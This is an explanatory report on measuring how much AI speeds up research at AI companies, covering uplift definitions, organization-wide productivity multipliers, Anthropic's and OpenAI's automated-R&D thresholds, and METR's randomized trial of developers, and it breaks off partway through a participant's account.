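# Measuring how much AI systems speed up an organization's research

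## What is being measured, and why tests of single agents do not show it

The quantity being measured is how much faster an organization's research advances because of all the AI it uses. People ask about this mostly for companies that develop AI, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, because their staff use each new model to help build the next one. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop on this practice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the practice was already widespread by then, and that company researchers often had new models for their own work before the public did. The workshop participants disagreed about how much difference this makes. Some expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, while others expected slower progress that levels off early. New data may not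 resolve the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

Much of this AI now runs as agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. One company may run thousands of them at once. Developers test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and most benchmarks score one agent working alone. They publish the scores in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Compute, the processing power used to train models and run experiments, is expensive and limited, so researchers have to choose which experiments get it.

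### From AI use to more capable models

Several steps lie between a researcher's use of an AI tool and a better model. The tool saves researchers time, and they use some of it to write more code and run more experiments. Some of the extra experiments yield research results, such as a training method that gets more out of the same chips. Engineers then use those results in the next training run, which produces a more capable model.

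Speeding up one step of research may do little to speed up the whole. If an engineer finishes a script in an hour instead of a day but the experiment then waits a week for chips, the finding arrives only slightly sooner. If the experiment tests a poor idea, it produces no finding, however quickly the script was written.

Each available method measures only one step between using AI and faster research, so anyone who relies on a single method must infer the rest. Randomized trials compare how long people take on tasks with and without AI, and staff surveys collect employees' estimates of the time they save. Company logs record the amount of code and the number of experiments. The scores of successive models show how fast capability is rising, but not what is causing the rise.

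AI also helps more with some parts of research than with others. Toner and colleagues divide the work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve compute. Engineers write the code, monitor experiments to keep them from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed most useful for engineering. One machine learning researcher there said models could do well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would otherwise have taken hours.

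### Two ways a single agent's score misleads

In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues that a company can gain a great deal from AI long before agents can complete whole research projects. It can combine people and AI so that researchers get the results of their ideas sooner. Paleka therefore rejects the inference that AI is not speeding up research much if agents rarely succeed at whole projects. Paleka is responding to an argument based on "time horizons", a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR of how long a task (in human working time) an agent can complete. According to that argument, the horizon will grow until it covers entire research projects, and its growth shows how close research is to speeding up.

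The tasks on Paleka's list are mundane:

- turning instructions into code, and guessing correctly what the researcher meant
- running experiments and fixing minor faults in the setup
- checking code for bugs and data for anomalies
- monitoring experiments and raising an alarm when something looks wrong

Routine tasks take up a large part of a researcher's time. They are also fairly easy to train a model for, because a company can generate many examples with a clear right answer or record how its own researchers do the work. Research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, is much harder to train, because it takes a long time to find out whether an idea was good. Paleka's view of what models cannot yet do may soon be out of date, but the argument would still hold, because it depends only on routine help being worth a lot.

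METR has made a similar objection to the reasoning in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic's overall argument misses the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Strong agents can mislead in the opposite direction, because something other than the agents may limit progress. A little arithmetic covers both cases. Suppose that a share *p* of the time a project takes goes to work that AI makes *s* times faster, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

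1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Take some invented figures. In one laboratory the agents cannot complete a single project alone, but they make 60% of the work four times faster. Projects there speed up by 1 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 1.8 times, although a test of autonomous research would give these agents a score of zero. In another laboratory the agents are so good that the staff's share of the work takes no time at all, but 80% of a project's calendar time goes to waiting for training runs. The speed-up there is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25 times. The weaker agents have done more for their laboratory. (The formula assumes that people go on doing the same projects in the same way. In practice they would adapt, perhaps by running smaller experiments or by starting another project while they wait.)

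In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) think at least some speed-up is plausible, but say that limited compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could reduce it. Agents that produce more code and experiments also give people more to review. Chan and colleagues add that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and leave out other parts of research, such as generating ideas and choosing among them.

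Test scores do give some information about acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding prediction records) to estimate the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the specialists' barely changed, at 20.5%. Neither group would have learned much from better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a benchmark of research tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected such scores by 2027. Success on long projects may therefore be a reason to expect acceleration, but failure on them is a poor reason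 to rule it out.

Benchmarks also can't show further improvement once a model reaches the top score, as Anthropic found when Claude Mythos Preview did so on many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests. That left the company with performance trends, which it calls highly noisy and backward-looking, and reports from its own staff, which it calls inherently subjective. Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough and propose tracking several together, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its compute, and what share of its research spending goes to capital.

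### Why the number matters

Toner and colleagues describe two ways automating AI research could raise the risks from AI. As AI does more of the work, people understand and control less of it. And if progress speeds up, everyone from researchers to legislators has less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond. In the worst scenarios, each improved model speeds up work on the next, so the acceleration compounds, and this may happen inside a company with few signs visible from outside.

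How bad this would be is disputed. METR's forecasters also considered four extreme events, such as world energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. The specialists' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that progress had tripled in speed, but a gap between them remained.

Anthropic and OpenAI have nonetheless written the pace of research into their safety rules. The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second condition has two parts:

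- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. The doubling must hold against the rate it would otherwise expect, and also against the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to more staff, more compute or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

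Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of baseline progress in one. Anthropic's example uses effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means growing effective compute roughly 81-fold in one year. If compute still grew only threefold in that year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Doubling the overall pace can therefore require research to go much more than twice as fast.

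An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) changed the text in April to exclude that reading. The policy now includes the reason, which is that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic requires only that AI's role be plausible, a much weaker standard than proof. In November 2026 METR published an outside assessment of the company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from that assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

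OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces generational improvements in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from its model o1 to o3, made in four weeks. If a model reaches Critical, the company is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

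The two companies' thresholds apply to different steps between using AI and producing better models. OpenAI's High level is about how much AI helps staff, and a company could reach it without its models improving any faster. Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold speed-up are both about the pace of progress, but a company could pass the first and remain far below the second. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not defined "superhuman research scientist" clearly enough to separate it from the narrow superhuman skills that models already have, and that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold.

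OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It was still using the High level that November, when it placed GPT-6.2 Astra in it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### What can distort an estimate

People change what they work on once they have AI. An employee of an AI company told the CSET workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (automatically scored practice tasks for training a model), far more than the employee could have made alone. Dividing the time a thousand handmade environments would have taken by the time the AI took gives an enormous speed-up, but nobody would have made a thousand by hand. The gain depends on what the additional environments were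 worth, which is one reason "productivity multiplier" has several meanings with very different values.

Growth in compute can produce the same result as faster research. In Anthropic's example, a year in which compute grew 27-fold and algorithms improved at their usual threefold rate would also give an 81-fold scale-up, with no contribution from AI. An analyst therefore has to know how much compute went into each model before crediting AI with the improvement, and companies rarely publish that. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team examined training compute at Anthropic and was confident that faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration there.

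Finally, nobody can observe the same organization over the same months without AI. The usual substitute is the organization's own past, but much else changes over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can steepen the trend whether or not AI did any of the research behind it. Claude Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend, and Anthropic attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. But the company was less confident in its conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold than it had been for any previous model. Rival companies are no better as a comparison, because they use AI too. A randomized trial can compare individual tasks done with and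 without AI, but it does not show what a whole company would have discovered in a year without it.

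## Different meanings of a productivity multiplier

Staff who say "AI makes us three times as productive" may mean that they finish their old work in a third of the time, that the work they do now would take three times as long without AI, or that their work has become three times as valuable. In one example from METR, these three multipliers for the same engineer are 1.67, 3 and 2.24, respectively. A multiplier for a whole organization has further possible meanings, and a figure of 3 can be a modest change or a very large one depending on which is meant.

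### Three kinds of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises productivity. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift for a person with fixed working time. It separates old tasks, which the person would do in a typical day without AI, from new tasks, which the person chooses to do once AI is available, whether or not they use it for each one.

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
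- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Value uplift is the value of what the person produces with AI, divided by the value of what the person produced without it. The mix of tasks may differ between the two.

METR's example is a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). A document takes an hour with or without AI. In the milder version, a pull request takes an hour without AI and half an hour with it. In the more extreme version, it takes five hours without AI and one hour with it.

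METR sets the value of a day's work at √(documents × pull requests), so the engineer needs some of each. If the engineer spends *h* hours on documents and 8 − *h* on pull requests, the value is greatest when *h* × (8 − *h*) is greatest, at *h* = 4. The engineer therefore spends four hours on each kind of work with or without AI, but completes more pull requests in those four hours with AI.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
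|---|---|---|
| A day's work without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| A day's work with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
| Uplift on old tasks | (4 + 4) / (4 + 2) = 1.33, or 33% | (4 + 4) / (4 + 0.8) = 1.67, or 67% |
| Value uplift | √32 / √16 = 1.41, or 41% | √16 / √3.2 = 2.24, or 124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | (4 + 8) / (4 + 4) = 1.5, or 50% | (4 + 20) / (4 + 4) = 3, or 200% |

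The two time-based figures in each column use the same hours per task and differ only in which day's work they count. This choice makes little difference when pull requests become twice as fast, but when they become five times as fast, one figure is three times the other.

### Why value uplift lies between the other two

In both versions value uplift is higher than uplift on old tasks and lower than uplift on new tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that this ordering holds generally under certain assumptions. Write *t*₀ and *t*₁ for the hours a task takes without and with AI, and *x*₀ and *x*₁ for how much of it the person does without and with AI. Summing over all tasks,

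uplift on old tasks = Σ *t*₀*x*₀ / Σ *t*₁*x*₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ *t*₀*x*₁ / Σ *t*₁*x*₁.

Value uplift is at least as large as uplift on old tasks. Suppose uplift on old tasks is *a*. With AI, the person can finish the old day's work in 1/*a* of a day, so in a full day they could do *a* times as much of every task and produce *a* times the value. They may find a mix of tasks that produces more value, but they have no reason to choose one that produces less.

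Suppose uplift on new tasks is *b*. Without AI, the new day's work would take *b* days, so in one day the person could have done 1/*b* of it, for 1/*b* of the value. Before AI, the person chose a different mix of tasks, which must have been worth at least that much. Value uplift is therefore at most *b*.

The argument assumes that people divide their time to get the most value, and that they know how much AI helps with each task. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, as it is under the square-root formula. When value has no natural unit and a person can only rank one day's work above another, Cunningham and Whitfill define value uplift as how many times longer the person would need without AI to do equally good work. Under the same scaling assumption, this ratio is the same whether "equally good" means as good as a day's work without AI or as good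 as a day's work with it.

The economist A. A. Konüs worked out this result for the cost of living in the 1920s, as part of the theory of price indices. Statisticians can measure inflation by pricing either the goods people used to buy or the goods they buy now. People switch towards goods that have become relatively cheap, so the old basket of goods overstates the rise in the cost of living and the new basket understates it. In the model of uplift, tasks correspond to goods and the hours they take correspond to prices. AI reduces those hours, so the old mix of tasks understates the benefit and the new mix overstates it.

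Where value uplift falls between the two bounds depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), an earlier draft on the same problem, considers tasks that took 10% of a person's time before AI made them five times faster. If the person needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, output rises by 8.7%, which matches the earlier formula for a project that AI only partly speeds up. If the person keeps spending 10% of their time on those tasks, output rises by 17.5%. At an elasticity of 2, it rises by 40%. If the sped-up tasks can replace all other work, it rises by 400%.

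The gain also depends on when the 10% is measured. If it is the share of time after AI arrived, the gain at an elasticity of 2 is 8.7% instead of 40%, because the tasks must have taken up far less time before. A company that knows only how its staff spend their time today cannot tell these cases apart. If it also knew the share from before AI, it could work out the elasticity and from that the gain.

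### Cadillac tasks

The gap between value uplift and uplift on new tasks is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because they take little effort with AI. Cunningham compares the effect of AI to selling a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota, rather than making all cars cheaper. Many people would then drive a Cadillac, but it would be a mistake to value their gain at the Cadillac's old price.

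Cunningham gives the example of spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand, a speed-up of roughly 100 times. By that count, an eight-hour day now contains 16 hours of work. But Cunningham would not have spent those eight hours on literature reviews, so the true gain is much less than a doubling. Either Cunningham or Whitfill also began building personal apps with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once it could produce a working app in a single attempt. Earlier, weaker tools had made such apps easier to build too, but not by enough to justify the effort, which suggests the apps were never very valuable.

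Even a small amount of this work can dominate an average. METR (2026) describes an academic who spends a tenth of the working week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without it. The academic could truthfully report a speed-up of almost four times, even though the website matters little to the research. Uplift on new tasks can exceed value uplift by any factor if the new tasks would have taken long enough without AI.

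Research staff do the same with code. Kwa (2026) lists things that people at METR have built with AI and would not have written by hand, including a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa also estimates a minimum value for these extras. Most people at METR get a speed-up of less than 25 times on them. If people use their time sensibly, an hour spent on extras with AI is worth at least an hour of the core code they would otherwise write by hand. An extra that would have taken an hour by hand is therefore worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of an hour of core work.

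### When the ordering fails

METR warns that people divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, which may differ from how much it actually helps. In METR's early-2025 study, people overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average.

A variation on the engineer's day, with invented figures, shows the effect such a mistake can have. Suppose a document and a pull request each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for a document but doesn't change the time for a pull request. The engineer believes the opposite, so they spend six hours on pull requests and two on documents, and finish 6 pull requests and 4 documents.

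- Uplift on old tasks is 8 / (2 + 4) = 1.33, or 33%.
- Uplift on new tasks is (4 + 6) / 8 = 1.25, or 25%.
- Value uplift is √24 / √16 = 1.22, or 22%.

Uplift on new tasks is now lower than uplift on old tasks, and value uplift is lower than both. The lower bound failed because it assumes the person chooses well with AI, which this engineer did not. The upper bound still holds because it assumes the person chose well without AI, which this engineer did.

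METR lists other reasons why the ordering can fail. People may spend time on AI tools that do not help yet, expecting to learn something useful for later. Giving staff an incentive to maximize their real productivity is difficult, and Kwa adds that they may write more code simply because doing it with AI is fun. There is also no standard way to divide a working day into tasks, so two analysts with the same records can arrive at different figures. The ordering therefore indicates the likely direction of an error but does not guarantee that the true value lies between two measured numbers.

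### Which tasks an estimate counts

Readers of a published speed-up need to know which tasks it covers. In a randomized trial, the mix of tasks depends on who chose them and when. METR thinks its two 2025 trials of software developers may have used a mix somewhere between old tasks and new ones. Some developers in the later trial said they had attempted different types of task with AI agents, choosing ones that suited AI. METR (2026) concluded that the differences in time might not correspond to differences in value.

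Giving everyone the same task removes that problem, because the mix of tasks cannot shift. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot covered only one task, the figure doesn't measure how much more valuable a researcher's whole week has become. It also compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

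Surveys have the same ambiguity. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff answer questions about their productivity by thinking of the tasks they do now, and so report something close to uplift on new tasks. In METR's own survey of technical workers, the median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording.

The choice of tasks matters just as much when the data come from records of AI use. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) is about the whole US economy, but a company could apply the same method to its own logs. For each of 100,000 conversations with its chatbot, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user actually spent. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

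Anthropic then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The company weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by the occupation's share of all wages, and counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the sample. The estimated increase in US labor productivity was 1.8% a year for ten years, assuming that adoption takes a decade and the models do not improve.

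METR restates the calculation more simply. People regularly use Claude for about 11% of O*NET tasks, weighted by wages, and an 80% time saving makes those tasks five times faster. The total gain is 0.11 × ln 5, which METR puts at about 17%. The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard rule for adding up efficiency gains across an economy. For changes as large as a fivefold speed-up, the rule is reliable only if people keep spending the same share of their time on each task.

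METR argues that the result is probably too high, even though weighting by how people spent their time before AI makes it look like a lower bound on value uplift. The reason is that each O*NET task is really a group of many different tasks. One group covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents". When someone asks Claude to write a memo from source material, the work may well go five times faster, but that doesn't mean everything the person used to do in that group now goes five times faster.

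Suppose an office worker used to spend an hour a day on invoices, which AI does not speed up. The worker now spends 50 minutes on invoices and 10 minutes writing memos with Claude that would have taken 50 minutes by hand. This group of tasks still takes an hour a day, and the conversations show a fivefold speed-up, so Anthropic's method would treat the whole hour as five times more productive. But uplift on the old tasks is zero. The new hour's work would have taken 100 minutes without AI, so uplift on the new tasks is 67%, and value uplift is somewhere between the two. With enough switching of this kind, the conversations could show a very large speed-up even though value barely increased.

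Better time estimates would not answer this objection. Anthropic checked Claude's estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times and found a rank correlation of 0.44, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' estimates. But even an exact figure for how long a memo would have taken by hand does not show whether anyone would have written it. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem, that people tend to bring Claude the tasks they think it will help with most, and adds that the conversations leave out time spent checking the output afterwards.

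Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would choose with and without AI, to find out how far they have switched. Cunningham also suggests adding an artificial delay to each use of AI, such as a five-minute form, to see which tasks people drop because they were barely worth doing.

### From one person to a whole organization

AI can benefit an organization in ways that are not visible in any one person's work, so a multiplier for the whole organization needs its own definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* (2026), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, describes four possible definitions.

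- Serial labor acceleration: suppose everyone at the company worked X times faster but had no help from AI, or only from the AI of 2020. At what X would the company be as productive as it is now?
- Parallel labor acceleration: suppose instead that the company had X times as many people, with the same range of skills and knowledge, and no AI. At what X would it be as productive as it is now?
- Current work acceleration: how many times longer would last week's work have taken the company without AI?
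- Share of work done by AI: what fraction of the work, such as lines of code, did AI produce?

Serial labor acceleration is close to value uplift for a whole company, because it compares what the company gets done overall and lets the mix of work change. It is also a demanding standard, because an acceleration of 4 means that AI is as useful as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. Cotra describes an acceleration of 10 as putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble", where ten days pass for each day outside.

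Ten times as many researchers would achieve much less than the same researchers working ten times faster, because some work has to happen in order. If a line of research has 12 steps, each of which takes a week of thought and depends on the step before, a researcher who works ten times faster finishes in about eight days. Ten researchers at normal speed still need 12 weeks, although nine of them can explore different ideas in the meantime. The ten also have to explain their work to one another. Cotra, who thinks AI may now be giving Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 10, doubts that hiring any number of people could have matched it.

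Survey respondents may not distinguish between different meanings of a productivity multiplier. METR asked technical workers how long they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would need to replace them. METR expected larger answers to the second question, because dividing work among people makes it less efficient, but the responses did not clearly show this.

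Current work acceleration is uplift on new tasks for the whole company, so Cadillac tasks inflate it. If staff spent part of last week on dashboards and diagrams that nobody would have made by hand, the total includes all the hours that making them by hand would have taken. A company could report a current work acceleration of 4 while its serial labor acceleration was well under 2.

The share of work done by AI is even harder to interpret. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI now writes 90% of the code. If the time spent on coding also falls by 90%, the researcher does the same work 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. If checking and directing the AI takes so long that coding time only halves, the speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.3. Research does not go ten times as fast just because people write only a tenth of the code. Greenblatt also points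 out that it is unclear how to count the time people spend learning enough about a problem to tell an AI what to do.

Greenblatt wrote the essay in response to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported a fourfold productivity gain from a staff survey but didn't make clear what the figure meant. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial labor acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt's median forecast for AI that can automate coding was four years away, but would have moved to about 1.3 years away if Greenblatt had been convinced that the serial figure was 4.

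None of the four is a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research produces results. In an earlier essay, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt explains that the reason for measuring labor separately is to avoid most of the disagreement about how much a shortage of compute holds research back.

A reader of that essay pointed out a problem with the definition. Developers train reasoning models partly on data that other AI systems generate or grade, in amounts no human staff could produce. Without AI for this purpose, a company might be unable to train such models at all, even if its employees worked twice as fast. Under the definition, a fairly weak model might therefore already count as more than doubling labor, although it does little of the employees' own work. Greenblatt replied that the measure should include only work that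 employees would or might otherwise do, and conceded that this made it less precise.

The reader then raised the opposite problem, that the narrower measure would miss an AI that helps little with employees' usual work but speeds up progress sharply by mass-producing training environments. This new work would be very valuable, unlike Cadillac tasks, which are worth far less than the hours they would have taken without AI. The reader suggested watching for either a doubling of ordinary labor or a speed-up of more than 1.5 times in overall progress. For the near term, Greenblatt proposed limiting the definition to research engineering, where a trial could in principle measure how much more productive AI makes engineers.

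## Randomized trials of developers, including the one that found a slowdown

In a randomized trial, tasks or people are assigned AI at random. Comparing AI users with other developers without random assignment can mislead, because some kinds of developers adopt AI sooner than others, and people use it for the tasks it suits. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except AI, including factors nobody recorded. Any difference in their results then comes from AI or from chance, and a confidence interval indicates how much chance could have contributed.

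### Assigning tasks or assigning people

When researchers randomize tasks, every developer works both with and without AI, so fast and slow developers appear on both sides and a small group can be enough. But researchers must list the tasks before assigning them, so they can't learn what extra work people would have taken on because of AI. The result is usually closer to uplift on old tasks than to value uplift. Work on one task can also affect the next. A developer who spends a morning with AI learning how a program handles errors may need less time that afternoon for a related task done without AI.

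When researchers randomize people, those with AI can use it for weeks and change what they work on. Such a trial could in principle measure value uplift, but researchers would have to put a value on different kinds of work, and they usually count something simpler, such as pull requests. Some developers also produce far more than others, so the trial needs many participants. If colleagues in different groups work together, some of AI's help reaches the group that is supposed to work without it. Randomizing whole teams reduces that problem but leaves fewer independent groups to compare.

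### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that randomized tasks. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects, whose code is public. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The average project was ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code. At least 40 of the tasks were in machine-learning libraries such as scikit-learn. METR told the developers that it wanted to know when models might greatly speed up AI research.

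The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks for their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split long ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. For each task they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
2. METR assigned each task by a simulated coin flip. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden.
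3. They worked through the tasks in any order and usually recorded their screens. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none.
4. They submitted each piece of work as a pull request, which another developer typically reviewed, and made any changes the reviewer asked for. They reported their active working time before and after the review, leaving out days spent waiting for a reviewer.

Most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. METR supplied the subscriptions and trained each developer in a 30-minute call. It paid them $150 an hour, with no bonus for finished tasks, since a bonus might have led them to split up their work or lower their standards.

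Chance alone can put harder tasks on one side, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with a regression:

log *T* = α + β × AI + δ × log *F* + ε.

*T* is the time a task took, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time needed without AI. "AI" is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if it was forbidden, and ε covers everything else that affected *T*. Logarithms turn the effect of AI into a percentage, so one very long task cannot dominate the result. The forecast does not have to match the exact number of minutes, as long as it is higher for harder tasks. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the assignment could not influence them. The estimated change in time is *e*^β − 1.

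Adjusting for the developers' forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown. In the raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer than the others, but the developers had forecast that those tasks would take longer even without AI (116 minutes, compared with 106 for the others). Dividing by the ratio of the forecasts gives 1.34 / (116/106) = 1.22, or 22% longer, and the regression gives 19%.

### The result and what people expected

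Allowing AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, which was about 40 percentage points away from the measured result. They thought they had worked 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had actually worked 1 / 1.19 = 0.84 times as fast.

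Outside experts' forecasts were further off. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and paid them more for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%. None of the machine-learning specialists expected a slowdown.

The developers had some idea of where AI would help. Correlations between their forecasts and the actual times were about 0.6. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. But they were too optimistic about all of the tasks. This is a problem for any survey that asks staff for a multiplier, because people can know which tasks suit AI and still misjudge its average effect.

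The 19% slowdown is the effect of allowing AI, and the developers used no AI chat or agent in about a sixth of the AI-allowed tasks for which METR analyzed recordings. About three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the average does not describe everyone. The confidence interval treats the 246 tasks as separate observations, so it accounts for chance in which tasks were assigned to allow AI, but not for the possibility that 16 other developers would have responded differently.

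### Which explanations the data support

The developers could stop using AI whenever it got in the way, so the slowdown needs explaining. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and unclear evidence on the other nine. They call this analysis speculative because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves little data for each comparison.

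Overoptimism is one of the five factors, and it explains why the developers kept using AI: they believed it was saving them a fifth of their time.

Of the possible explanations for the slowdown, developers' familiarity with the code has the best direct support. Before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, developers rated their experience with that kind of task. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do without looking anything up. One developer, who had never worked with Git hooks, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. METR collected these ratings only in the second half of the trial and describes the evidence as moderate.

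The evidence that large, mature projects are hard for AI comes mainly from the developers' comments. They described agents that edited unrelated code or lacked information about why an odd-looking line was needed to handle older data. METR did not compare larger projects with smaller ones.

METR lists the AI's unreliability among the likely causes of the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the agent's suggestions in Cursor. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. METR labeled screen recordings and found that, on tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. If those tasks also took 19% longer, the two activities together took about 0.13 × 1.19, or 15%, of the time the work would have taken without AI. To save any time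 overall, AI had to reduce the time spent writing code and finding information by at least that much plus the time spent writing prompts. METR is unsure whether waiting contributed to the slowdown, since some developers said they never waited more than 20 seconds.

There is little evidence that the slowdown came from inexperience with Cursor, which only 44% of the developers had used before. Developers with and without Cursor experience slowed down by similar amounts, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made no clear difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor use did work faster with AI. This could be because the skill takes a long time to build or because this person had become slower without AI, and one person's results are not enough to tell which. Borg (2025) reports a controlled experiment from late 2024 in which practice appears to matter more.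 AI cut the median completion time by 30.7% overall, while the estimated effect for habitual AI users was 55.9%.

Checks on the trial's methods also supported the finding of a slowdown. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by video length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. Among developers who finished every assigned task, it was 21%. METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. It could not rule out an effect from the order of work, because developers knew which tasks allowed AI and might have done the others when they were least tired.

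### One participant's tasks

Domenic Denicola, the only active maintainer of jsdom, took part in the trial and published an account of it. The jsdom project recreates most of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. Over about a month of weekends, Denicola did 19 tasks, nine of them with AI, and recorded 31.25 hours of work.

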